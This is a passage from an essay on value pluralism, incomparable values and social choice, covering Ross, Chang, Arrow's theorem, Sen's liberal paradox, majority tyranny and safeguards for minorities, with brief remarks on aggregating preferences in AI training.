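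Fixed weights avoid this sudden jump. Marta, who gives relatives triple weight, would hire her brother if the stranger were only a little better, but she would not flood the town to keep him dry. Her method fails when small benefits add up. Suppose she can save each of the town's 10,000 residents a tedious hour, worth half a unit to each, but only by staying at her desk while her brother's house burns down with him inside. Rescuing him is worth 1,000 units to him, which Marta counts as 3,000. The residents would gain 5,000, so she would have to leave him there. If she gave him a weight of ten, she would rescue him in this town but not in one with 30,000 residents.

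People could instead let the weights vary with the context, as most participants in the war experiment did when they learned who had supported the war or volunteered for it. The official might count relatives triple in private life but give them no extra weight when she acts for the town. The stranger would then get the post, and she could still spend her own savings on her brother. This may well be the right rule for a town with courts and poor relief. But suppose there is a famine, the post comes with the key to the only granary, and every other official feeds his own relatives first. If she follows the rule, her brother's children may starve. She could add an exception for famines, but she would have to decide how hungry a town must be to qualify. For that, she would need to know how much family matters compared with impartial service in a town that hungry, which is what she wanted to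 learn from the rule.

A complete set of exceptions might exist even if nobody could write it down. Every conflict would then have a right answer but no usable formula for finding it.

### Several values and no master value

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which is a form of, or a means to, another. Monists think there is only one. A utilitarian, for example, can care a great deal about loyalty, but only because of what it does for people's well-being.

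Isaiah Berlin defended pluralism in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He thought ordinary experience shows us equally ultimate ends, some of which we can achieve only by sacrificing others. He argued that assuming all values can be graded on one scale makes moral decisions look like calculations one could do with a slide rule. He blamed the faith in a final solution, in which every value is satisfied at once, for the slaughter of people in the name of justice, progress or the happiness of future generations.

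Berlin's history is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found the correct ranking, but it does not show that there isn't one. The correct ranking might put avoiding slaughter near the top. Values can also conflict and still be comparable. A child who can afford only one of two cakes may still know which is nicer. Berlin himself thought that we must weigh liberty against equality, security and other values, and that we are right to restrict liberty by making children go to school. So he presumably believed that some conflicts between values have better and worse answers.

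Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, described how this might work. He thought we have several prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it our actual duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. His list, which he did not claim was complete, includes keeping promises, making up for wrongs we have done, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving ourselves and not harming anyone. He also thought relationships such as child to parent create duties, so the official probably has a duty to her brother.

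Ross argued that these duties cannot all be versions of a duty to do as much good as possible. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Most people would not think the extra unit justifies breaking the promise. A utilitarian may reply that broken promises damage trust. Ross accepted this for the sake of argument. If keeping the promise adds *x* units of good through its effect on trust, and breaking it does *y* units of harm, then keeping it produces 1,000 + *x* and breaking it produces 1,001 − *y*. But suppose the other person would instead gain 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is tiny. Breaking the promise now produces 1,000 + *x* + *z*, slightly more than keeping it, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it. Ross thought only a much larger difference would justify this.

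Ross did not say how much larger, because he did not think there was a formula. He believed that the general duties are as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic to a mature person who has thought about them, but that no principle tells us what to do when they conflict. He compared our final verdict to the judgment that a poem is beautiful on the whole, which nobody deduces from a list of its merits and defects. The official would have to study her situation until she formed a considered opinion about which duty was more pressing, and she could never be certain she was right. This seems to describe accurately how thoughtful people make hard decisions, but it gives them little help when they disagree. If Marta and Anton both study the case carefully and reach opposite conclusions, Ross can say that at least one of them is wrong but has no principle for working out which.

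### Regret after the right choice

In 1965, the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that resolving a moral conflict differs from resolving a conflict between beliefs. If someone discovers that two of her beliefs are inconsistent and works out which is false, she gives up the false one and has no reason to miss it. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life does not give up the thought that she ought to keep her promises, and she may reasonably regret breaking this one even if she is sure she did the right thing. Similarly, an official who rightly turns her brother away may still owe him an explanation and some help finding other work.

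In *Moral Disagreement*, Caven (2015) agrees that people commonly feel such a loss. He thinks it shows that they treat several values as distinct, even though they usually reach an overall verdict. But he presents this as a claim about psychology, which does not prove that there really are several values.

Regret is weaker evidence that values cannot be ranked. Griffin pointed out that what we lose by choosing one option may be irreplaceable even when we clearly prefer the other. Someone who would rather have two scoops of vanilla ice cream than one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Regret can also arise when both options involve the same value. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and no one would expect her to feel less anguish because the same value is at stake on both sides.

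### An extra thousand dollars

A more precise argument starts with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. Should we conclude that they are equally good? Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out the reasoning against this under the name of the small-improvement argument. Suppose the lawyer would earn $80,000 a year:

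1. The legal career at $80,000 is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career at $81,000 is better than the legal career at $80,000.
3. The legal career at $81,000 is not better than the musical career.
4. If the legal career at $80,000 and the musical career were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So they are not equally good, and neither is better.

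If each career were worth 50 points, the raise might bring the legal career to 51, and the choice would be easy. But most people who found the choice hard would still find it hard after the raise. The hiring case could be similar. Suppose the official thinks neither choice is better, then learns that the stranger could start a day earlier. If the two choices had been exactly balanced, that one day would settle the matter.

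We might not trust our opinions about particular careers, so Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not depend on them. At some very high salary the legal career is better than the musical one, and at some very low salary it is worse. She finds it plausible that a single dollar can never turn the worse of two very different careers into the better one. If so, there must be a salary in between at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers cannot be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one.

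The argument does not apply to every conflict. Chang notes that a superb example of one kind of thing can usually be compared with a pitiful example of another. Almost any successful musical career is better than a miserable legal one, and an official whose brother is bleeding to death does not have to agonise over missing a routine meeting. So values can still be partly ranked, with gaps where the stakes on each side are closer.

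### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable, so reason permits either choice and what the person wants to do can settle it. He also thinks that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, someone willing to put a price on companionship is not capable of having it. He does not explain the indignation by saying that companionship is worth more than money, because then everyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that whether two things are incomparable would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. This matters for shared values because being a good sister might rule out such comparisons in one culture but not in another.

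Chang thinks that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par", and reserves "incomparable" for options that have no positive relation of value. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, assuming that neither was more creative and that they were not equally creative. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

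Arguments that proceed by many small steps can go badly wrong. One extra hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald, yet a man with a full head of hair is not bald. Some philosophers, including John Broome, think that hard comparisons resemble borderline cases of baldness. In their view, "better" is vague, so it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the small-improvement argument cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from incomparability. Chang has since accepted that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she argues against vagueness separately. If a man is borderline bald, we can simply decide to call him bald, and there is nothing more to find out. But she thinks that deciding to call the legal career better would not tell us how the careers compare.

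Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incomparability, but his argument depends on a principle to which several philosophers have found counterexamples. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* questions his argument too, and presents a formal model that allows both. So some gaps in a ranking might be due to vagueness and others to incomparability.

The remaining possibility is that one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and we do not know which. Chang answers with the example of someone tasting a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. If neither tastes better to her, and a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either, it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. This is convincing about drinks, because she is the authority on what tastes better to her, but the official has no such authority over what is right. Chang's other example is closer to the official's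 situation. A philosophy department has to decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent. After reading everything and consulting widely, the committee concludes that neither has. Chang thinks the committee's careful work gives it positive evidence for this conclusion, and that it has not just failed to find the answer. That seems fair, although a careful committee can still miss something.

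The official still has to hire somebody. If the two choices are on a par, Chang would say the official can justify either. If they are incomparable in Chang's narrower sense, Chang thinks the official can justify neither, but others, such as Amartya Sen, think it is enough to choose an option that is not worse than any other. If there is a right answer that nobody can find, it does not help the official choose.

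Allowing either choice can cause trouble when choices repeat. Suppose the town hires the stranger, replaces him a year later with the brother, and then replaces the brother with a second stranger who is slightly less able than the first. Each replacement may be no worse than the person he replaces, yet the town ends up with a worse clerk than it started with. Broome thinks people who change their minds in this way are irrational unless they disown their earlier choice. The town could avoid the problem by following its first decision in later cases, but then its ranking of family and group would depend on what it happened to do first.

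### Cooperation as a tie-breaker

If the shared values contain only a partial ranking, people could try to complete it with a further standard. Curry and colleagues suggest greater cooperation, the standard by which people condemn bank robbers despite their loyalty to each other. They think people also use this standard to approve of uncooperative behaviour only when it makes greater cooperation possible. For example, people admire an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime, because her disobedience helps a larger group to cooperate. This is a prediction about what people will approve of, so anyone who uses it to decide what is right also needs the bridge principle that greater cooperation is better.

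They would also need to measure cooperation. Suppose the whistleblower's firm employs 2,000 people and is poisoning a well that fifty households use. If we count the people who will stop working together when the firm closes, she should keep quiet. If we count what people gain and lose, she should probably speak up, but then we have to compare the workers' wages with the households' health. Game theory does not provide that comparison, because it can predict what each player will do from that player's own preferences, without a common scale for different players' gains.

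It is also unclear whether people share this standard. Evidence from sixty societies indicates that people approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, but it does not show that they value cooperation itself or want more of it to win every conflict. A man who feeds his brother, for example, is usually thinking about his brother rather than about cooperation. Cooperation might explain why people hold their values even if they would not accept it as a way to settle conflicts between them.

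The standard could also be harsh on people who have little to offer. An old man with severe dementia and no relatives may never be able to return a favour, and a group that neglected him might cooperate just as well. Or suppose a large, well-organised majority forces a few outsiders to do its worst jobs. Curry and colleagues could correctly reply that the majority is missing an opportunity to cooperate with the outsiders too, but someone would have to show that this opportunity is the greater one.

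### Well-being as a common currency

Joshua Greene, the psychologist behind the dual-process model, proposed another tie-breaker in *Moral Tribes* (2013). He thinks moral intuitions help people cooperate within a group but often make things worse between groups whose moralities differ. Such groups need a common currency for comparing their values, and Greene proposes happiness, or well-being, with everybody's counting equally. He argues that if we keep asking people why they care about something, their answers usually end with how somebody's life goes. He offers well-being as common ground rather than as the moral truth, so he does not need to prove that it is the correct standard.

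Well-being is easier to measure than cooperation, because researchers can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. In the hiring case, the post might raise the brother's satisfaction by 3 points on a ten-point scale, while the stranger's better work would raise each of 10,000 residents' satisfaction by 0.001. The residents would gain 10 points in total, so the stranger should get the post. But no survey could detect a change of 0.001, and one person's 3 points may not mean the same as another's. The official would have to guess, although a guess is often good enough. For example, a meal clearly does more for a starving man than for one who has just had lunch.

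Well-being is a better candidate for common ground than most values, because nearly everyone cares about some people's well-being. Far fewer people count everyone's equally. In all 42 nations where Romano and his colleagues tested them, people gave more to compatriots than to foreigners. Marta would triple her brother's 3 points to 9, which is still slightly fewer than the stranger's. People who disagree about family and group agree that well-being matters, but they disagree about whose should count for more. Greene settles this by requiring impartiality, which is one of the things in dispute.

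Greene's currency of happiness also allows us to sacrifice anyone whose loss is smaller than the sum of other people's gains. If humiliating the brother in the town square lowered his happiness by 3 points and raised each resident's by 0.001, the arithmetic could favour it in a large enough town. Greene has a good reply to the more serious charge that utilitarians would have to accept slavery. Being a slave makes a person miserable, while owning one makes the owner only slightly happier, so slavery is very unlikely to increase happiness in the real world. He thinks people who find the charge convincing are confusing happiness with wealth. The reply works less well for smaller burdens, such as the noise that a few streets near an airport put up with so that millions can fly cheaply. It also protects a minority only as long as the minority's losses outweigh other people's gains.

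### Four principles at the bedside

Doctors have to resolve conflicts between values whether or not philosophers can rank them. Since 1979, many have learned to do so from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The book uses four principles: autonomy (letting people make their own decisions), non-maleficence (not harming them), beneficence (helping them) and justice. Beauchamp and Childress base these on what they call the common morality, the norms shared by all people who are committed to morality. The claim that all such people share these norms is hard to test, because one could always say that somebody who rejects them is not committed to morality.

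The principles have no fixed order. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness will die without a blood transfusion but refuses it on religious grounds. Beneficence favours giving him blood, but autonomy favours respecting his refusal. Beauchamp and Childress recommend two methods for such conflicts, specification and balancing. Specification makes a principle more exact, for example by turning "respect autonomy" into "respect the refusals of competent adults who understand the consequences". This settles the case if the patient is forty and lucid. If he is fifteen, the doctors may have to use balancing, which means judging which principle has more weight in the circumstances and giving reasons. Balancing is close to what Ross recommended and has the same weakness, which is that two careful doctors can balance the same principles differently.

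Christen, Ineichen and Tanner (2014), in *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?*, tested whether people see the four principles as especially moral. They surveyed 317 people about fourteen values relevant to medicine, and 247 people about fourteen values relevant to business and finance. Most were students at the University of Zurich. Participants rated each value on six-point scales for how moral it was, whether it was oriented towards the community or the self, and whether it was cooperative or competitive. A fourth scale, on principles and consequences, had little connection with the others. The researchers then grouped values with similar ratings.

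In medicine, the most moral group consisted of respect, loyalty, responsibility and honesty, and included none of the four principles. Non-maleficence and care (the survey's word for beneficence) came fairly close, but autonomy was nearer to cost-effectiveness, reputation and performance. In the business survey, non-maleficence and fairness did belong to the most moral group. Christen and colleagues conclude that their results conflict with the claim that the principles come from a common morality.

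The results are weaker evidence than this suggests. Autonomy means letting patients decide for themselves, so people could rate it as self-oriented and still think it very wrong to operate on someone against his will. Respect and responsibility are also broader than the four principles and may include parts of them. The researchers acknowledge that a survey in one country cannot show what people share across cultures.

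Christen and colleagues suggest that the ratings were low because people who often see good reasons to override a value may come to think of it as less moral. Medical students learn about the principles mainly through cases in which two of them conflict, and surgeons have to injure patients to help them. The researchers did not test this explanation, but participants who had worked in medicine, where a nurse may have to choose between a patient and a senior doctor, rated loyalty as less moral than the students did.

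## Majority tyranny and the limits of voting rules

Two careful people can share every value on the list and still weigh those values differently, and whole societies seem to do the same. A town cannot wait for everyone to agree before it fills its posts, so it needs an aggregation rule. The obvious one is a majority vote.

### Three voters and no order

Suppose Marta, Anton and another resident, Lena, form a committee to decide how the town should fill its posts. They can let officials hire relatives who need work, which favours family. They can always hire the most able applicant, which favours the group. Or they can draw lots among everyone able to do the job, which Lena considers fairest. All three care about all three values, but they rank them differently.

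| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Family | Group | Fairness |
| Anton | Group | Fairness | Family |
| Lena | Fairness | Family | Group |

Marta and Lena prefer family to the group, so family wins that vote by two to one. Marta and Anton prefer the group to fairness, so the group wins that one. Anton and Lena prefer fairness to family, so fairness wins the third vote, even though family beat the group and the group beat fairness. The majority preferences form a cycle, and whichever policy the committee adopts, two of its three members would rather have a different one.

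Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Each of the three members has a consistent ranking, and the inconsistency appears only when they count votes.

The committee could still reach a decision by voting on two policies and then putting the winner against the third. If it starts with family against the group, fairness wins in the end. If it starts with the group against fairness, family wins, and if it starts with fairness against family, the group wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result, even if everyone votes honestly.

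If three voters were each equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, a cycle would occur one time in 18. With a very large number of voters, it would occur about one time in 11. Real people's rankings tend to resemble each other, which probably makes cycles rarer.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He started with conditions that a good rule might have to meet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains in detail. In plain words, they are:

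1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
5. The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets all of them except the second.

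Few people want to give up the third or fourth condition, and weakening the second does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if we require only strict preferences to be consistent, and not ties, every rule that meets the other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. So most attempts to avoid the theorem's conclusion give up the first or fifth condition, or add information about how strongly people feel.

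Giving up the first condition makes sense if people's rankings follow a pattern. Suppose the town is deciding only how much preference to give relatives: none, a little or a lot. Each voter has a favourite level and likes the others less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles if the number of voters is odd, and that the favourite of the voter in the middle wins. The committee's rankings cannot fit on a line like this, because nobody would then put the middle option last, and family, the group and fairness each come last for somebody. Discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to such a pattern, but when people care about several values, there may be no single line that fits their rankings.

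The Borda count does not meet the fifth condition. With four options, each voter's first choice gets four points, the second gets three, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. When told that voters could manipulate his method this way, Borda reportedly replied that it was meant for honest people.

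Similar problems arise in AI. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write that, under idealised conditions, a standard way of training AI systems on people's comparisons of answers ranks those answers as a Borda count would. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) proves impossibility results like Arrow's for rules that use only a sample of people's preferences.

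Arrow's theorem may even seem to threaten a single person's judgment, if we replace the voters with her values. The official might rank three applicants one way by family, another by group and a third by fairness, and she would have to combine the rankings. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem does not apply here. Voters can change their minds, so a voting rule has to handle any rankings they might have, but a value can rank a given set of options in only one way. This seems right, although the official still has to find a good way to combine her rankings.

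Arrow's theorem limits what anyone can work out from people's rankings alone. It does not show that values have no correct order. If a correct order exists, it remains correct even when a committee's majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Sen's liberal paradox

People often complain that majority rule is illiberal, because your neighbours could outvote you on the colour of your own walls. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that a related problem affects every rule that respects unanimous preferences. Economists call this respect for unanimity, which is Arrow's third condition, "Paretian" after Vilfredo Pareto.

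Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* considers whether a prude, a lewd man or nobody should read a book. A liberal would let each man decide about his own reading. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so on that question nobody should read it. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so on that question he should. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. These three preferences form a cycle, so whichever option is chosen, another ranks above it.

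Sen showed that any rule that accepts every possible set of preferences, respects unanimity and lets at least two people each decide one private matter will sometimes produce a cycle. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that a version of this problem affects Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom.

Most liberals would probably let the lewd man read the book and leave the prude alone, even though both men would prefer that the prude read it instead. Liberals can argue that this unanimous preference deserves less respect because each man is partly trying to control what the other reads. The two men could instead sign a contract requiring the prude to read the book, but then somebody would have to check that he did. So even unanimity can be a poor guide when people have strong preferences about how others live.

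### What makes a majority tyrannical

*Alexis de Tocqueville's Perspective from France* attributes the phrase "tyranny of the majority" to John Adams and credits Tocqueville with making it popular. Fear of such tyranny was already central to the debate over the American constitution. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), James Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens who share a passion or interest opposed to other people's rights or to the lasting interests of the community. A minority faction can cause trouble, but the majority can usually outvote it. When the faction is a majority, voting gives it the power to do what it wants. For example, it can save its own members money by overtaxing the minority.

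Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, asked why people who distrust one man with absolute power should trust a majority with it. He pointed out that a majority can tyrannize people legally, by making oppressive laws. He also described how hard it was for a wronged American to get help in the 1830s, because public opinion was the majority's opinion, the legislature represented the majority, juries were drawn from it, and in some states it elected the judges.

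In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill added that phrases like "self-government" are misleading, because the people who exercise power are not always those subject to it. He was at least as worried about social pressure as about law. If the town's majority never passed a law against a small sect but refused to employ its members or speak to them, the sect might be worse off than under many laws. This report uses a narrower definition, in which tyranny of the majority occurs when a larger group uses a collective decision rule to impose serious and unjustified burdens on a smaller one. Shunning is outside this definition because nobody votes on it, and constitutional safeguards do little to prevent it.

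People can lose a vote without suffering tyranny. If 60 percent of a town votes to move market day from Tuesday to Thursday, the other 40 percent have to change their shopping habits. If the same 60 percent votes to confiscate the minority's houses, the burden is far more serious, and it is hard to imagine what could justify it.

A serious burden may also be justified. Slave owners lost a great deal when slavery was abolished, but they had no right to keep what they lost. Tocqueville mentions aristocrats who can never win over the majority because doing so would mean giving up the privileges in dispute. They might lose every vote on those privileges and still have no good complaint. Identifying tyranny therefore requires judging which burdens are justified, as well as counting votes and measuring losses, and people who weigh values differently may disagree about which burdens are justified.

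### The same people losing every time

Imagine a town of 100 people that votes on 100 disputed questions. The same 70 people vote together every time and win every vote, while the other 30 win none.

In a second town, every vote also ends 70 to 30, but the people on each side keep changing, and each resident wins 70 times. The two towns' election results look identical, and in both, residents are on the winning side 7,000 times in total. But in the first town the same people always lose, which makes them a persistent minority, a group that is outvoted on most questions.

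Tocqueville thought that American parties accepted the majority's right to rule because each hoped to benefit from it later. People in the second town have this reason to accept their losses, but the 30 people in the first town do not. Telling them that their votes count equally may not help, since every result would have been the same if they had all stayed at home.

Whether this is tyranny depends on the questions. If all 100 are about the design of street lamps, the minority has reason to be annoyed but bears no serious burden. If they include whether the minority's children can learn in their own language and whether its dead can have a cemetery, the case for calling it tyranny is much stronger. Many small defeats could also add up to a serious burden.

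A single vote can do great harm too. Suppose a proposal would benefit 51 people by 1 unit each and harm the other 49 by 10 units each. It passes by 51 to 49. The winners gain 51 units and the losers lose 490, so the total falls by 439. Majority rule doesn't account for this because a vote counts the same whether the voter barely cares or stands to lose their home.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding up gains and losses would have protected the 49. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument for adding them up. He considered risky prospects, such as a coin toss that decides who gets a benefit, and made three assumptions:

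1. Each person ranks prospects by their expected utility, which is the average of how good that person considers the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.
2. The collective ranking has an expected utility of its own.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, the collective ranking treats them as equally good.

It follows that collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

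W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility and *a*₁ is its weight, and so on for all *n* people. If we also assume that benefiting somebody without hurting anybody is an improvement, every weight is positive.

A small example shows why a sum appears. In one prospect, a coin toss gives Marta and Anton 1 unit each if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. In another, heads gives 1 unit to Marta only and tails gives 1 unit to Anton only. Each of them has a half chance of 1 unit either way, so both are indifferent, and the two prospects must be equally good collectively. Write W(1, 0) for the collective utility when Marta gets 1 and Anton gets 0. Then

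½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1).

If we set W(0, 0) at zero, W(1, 1) equals W(1, 0) plus W(0, 1), which means benefiting both people is worth as much as benefiting Marta alone plus benefiting Anton alone.

Someone who cares about equality could reject this step. The first coin toss always leaves Marta and Anton equal, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Harsanyi can reply that neither of them minds, so it is unclear for whose sake anyone should prefer the first. That reply is reasonable, but an egalitarian may think an unequal outcome can be unfair even if everyone was happy to take the risk.

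Even with equal weights, adding up gains and losses can favor sacrificing one person for small gains to many others, and Greene's currency of happiness could do the same. Suppose a soap factory would give one man a painful lung disease, a loss of 1,000 units, and save each of 20,000 residents a little money, a gain of 0.06 units each. The residents would gain 1,200 units in total, more than the man would lose, so by this rule the factory should open.

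Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst off, avoids this result if the sick man would be the worst-off person in town. But if applied to every decision, it could also block a policy that greatly helped 20,000 people because it slightly hurt the worst-off person. A compromise requires deciding how much extra weight to give the badly off, and people disagree about that too.

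### Comparing one person's loss with another's

The claim that the 49 lose 10 units each and the 51 gain only 1 each is also harder to justify than it looks. Arrow denied that it made sense to add one person's utility to another's. He accepted that preferences may vary in strength, but thought there was no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to offset another's.

People's choices between gambles can show how much they care about one thing compared with another. If Anton would accept an even chance of losing his garden for an even chance of getting a new house, we learn something about how he compares the two. His choices don't show whether he cares more about his garden than Marta does about hers, because his utilities would describe exactly the same choices if we multiplied them all by ten.

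This can reverse the result. If we multiply the utilities of the 51 by ten, they gain 510 units while the 49 lose 490, so the proposal now increases the total. Harsanyi's theorem does not prevent this, because it does not determine the weights. Sen also proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape Arrow's problem unless we can compare those strengths between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

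One solution is to score everyone's best possible outcome as 1 and their worst as 0. This treats people equally in one sense, but if one man's worst outcome is a dull afternoon and another's is torture, the two count equally. We could instead ask how much people would pay for the outcome they prefer, but a rich man may pay more to protect his view than a poor man can afford to pay to protect his home.

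Another solution is to let people grade the options as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and choose the option with the highest median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this can meet all Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. But if people may have very different standards for the same grade, a result closely related to Arrow's applies. Voters also have a reason to exaggerate, since calling a rival option "terrible" may help to defeat it.

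Rough comparisons are still often good enough, as with the starving man's meal, but a town should be less confident when a decision depends on whether one group's loss is twice or three times another's gain.

### Safeguards and their costs

If voting and adding up welfare can both treat some people badly, a town may want to limit both. Rights prevent the majority from making some decisions. Tocqueville thought a democracy with an independent judiciary and an executive with some power of its own could avoid tyranny. A right to one's home would protect the 49 if the proposal were to demolish their houses, but not if their losses came from higher bus fares. The persistent minority could keep its cemetery and still lose every vote on roads, schools and taxes. Rights can also protect the wrong people, as when slave owners appealed to their property rights.

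Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal that hurts the 49 would fail, but a bloc of 70 percent could still pass anything. A three-quarters rule would stop the bloc by giving the minority a veto. But suppose an old law benefits 30 people by 1 unit each and harms the other 70 by 10 units each. The 30 could block its repeal, even though it does 700 units of harm and 30 of benefit. Supermajority rules favour the status quo, whether or not it is fair. The nineteenth-century politician John C. Calhoun wanted to give each major interest in the United States a veto, which would have let the slave states, a minority, protect slavery.

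According to *Tyranny of the Majority*, Mill supported proportional representation. It would give the persistent minority 30 percent of the seats in the town's assembly, but the minority might still lose every vote there. More radically, the minority could decide 30 of the 100 questions. If all the questions matter equally to everyone, the total number of times residents get their way would fall from 7,000 to 5,800. But the minority could choose the questions that mattered most to it. If each member cared three times as much about those questions as each member of the majority did, letting the minority decide them would increase total welfare, since 30 × 3 is more than 70. However, no group should get a proportional share of every decision. For example, if 30 percent of the town wants to expel a family, it should not succeed 30 percent of the time.

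Local autonomy could help if most of the minority live in the same part of town. Suppose their district has 40 residents, 30 from the minority and 10 from the larger bloc. The 30 can run their own schools, but the 10 become a persistent minority. Madison warned that small communities have fewer competing interests, which makes it easier for a majority to form and oppress the rest. He preferred a large republic with so many factions that none could easily dominate. His solution is promising when alliances shift, but it helps much less in a society permanently divided into two camps. Local autonomy also cannot settle disputes that cross district borders, such as who may pollute a river.

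Bargaining could have prevented the harm to the 49. If each of them gave up 2 units instead of losing 10, the 51 would receive 98 units in total, almost twice what the proposal would have given them. This assumes that people can transfer welfare like money and trust each other to keep the deal. Bargaining also rewards threats, because a majority that receives 98 units for dropping one harmful proposal has a reason to make another. And a persistent minority may have nothing to offer, because a disciplined majority does not need its votes.

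The town could give every resident 100 votes to distribute across the 100 questions. If the 70 spread theirs evenly, they would cast 70 votes on each question. The 30 could then each cast ten votes on each of ten questions, winning those ten by 300 votes to 70. But if the majority guessed which questions those were, it could concentrate its votes there too.

### Who chooses the safeguards

Somebody has to decide which safeguards to adopt. If the 70 percent decide by majority vote, they can choose safeguards that don't restrict them, or repeal them later. If the town requires a three-quarters majority to change its constitution, somebody had to choose that requirement too. Madison noted that nobody may judge his own case, yet in politics the parties to a dispute have to judge it because there is no one else. The same objection applies to whoever builds protections into an AI system that learns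 people's values.

Winning a vote under its own procedure does not justify a rule, since a dictator would choose dictatorship. Harsanyi and Rawls both suggested asking what people would choose if they did not know what their position in society would be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people affected by the harmful proposal would expect to lose 4.39 units, so she would reject it. But Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed on the same question that the soap factory raised. Harsanyi thought that people in this situation would choose the rules with the highest average utility, while Rawls thought that they would give priority to the worst off.

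Shared values might offer a better way to stop the regress. The town can agree that nobody may kill, torture or enslave a resident, or let one starve as punishment for belonging to the wrong group, without agreeing on a complete ranking. People who put family first and people who put the group first can both accept these prohibitions. Tocqueville similarly wrote that a majority of mankind, not just of one nation, had made the law of justice, so someone who disobeys an unjust law could appeal from a particular people to humanity.

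If the proposal only appealed to a larger vote, it would not help much, because large parts of humanity have accepted slavery. People also tend to judge distant wrongs less harshly, so even a value that everyone shares may not protect outsiders. The proposal is more convincing if the list has to be acceptable to the minorities it protects. Their acceptance would give them a reason to trust the list that they would lack if the majority had written it alone, though it would not prove that the list is morally correct.

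### A right whose scope is disputed

Suppose everyone in the town sincerely agrees that people have a right to practise their religion. The religion of 30 percent of residents requires them to slaughter animals without stunning them first. The other 70 percent think this is cruel and want to ban it. The two groups disagree about whether the right covers this kind of slaughter.

If the majority decides what the right covers, it will protect only the practices it is willing to allow. If the religious minority decides, it can exempt itself from any law by saying that its religion requires an exemption. Judges may be more impartial than either group, but they will have to weigh religious freedom against animal suffering, and they may do so differently, since the list of shared values does not include how much each should count.

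Mill proposed drawing such lines by the principle that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. This would protect prayers that the neighbours find offensive. In the case of slaughter, people who disagreed about the right could now disagree about whether animals count as "others" and about how much additional suffering the practice causes. Veterinary scientists could at least investigate the question about suffering.

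The town could try to avoid the dispute by protecting only what everyone agrees to protect, but this could exclude people who need protection more than most. In Mill's account of religious toleration, some people would tolerate anyone except a Catholic or a Unitarian, others would tolerate anyone who believed in revealed religion, and a few would go further but still insist on belief in God and an afterlife. The only people they would all tolerate are believers in revealed religion who are neither Catholic nor Unitarian. A right limited to that group would leave out Catholics, Unitarians and atheists.

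## How AI training combines judgments that disagree

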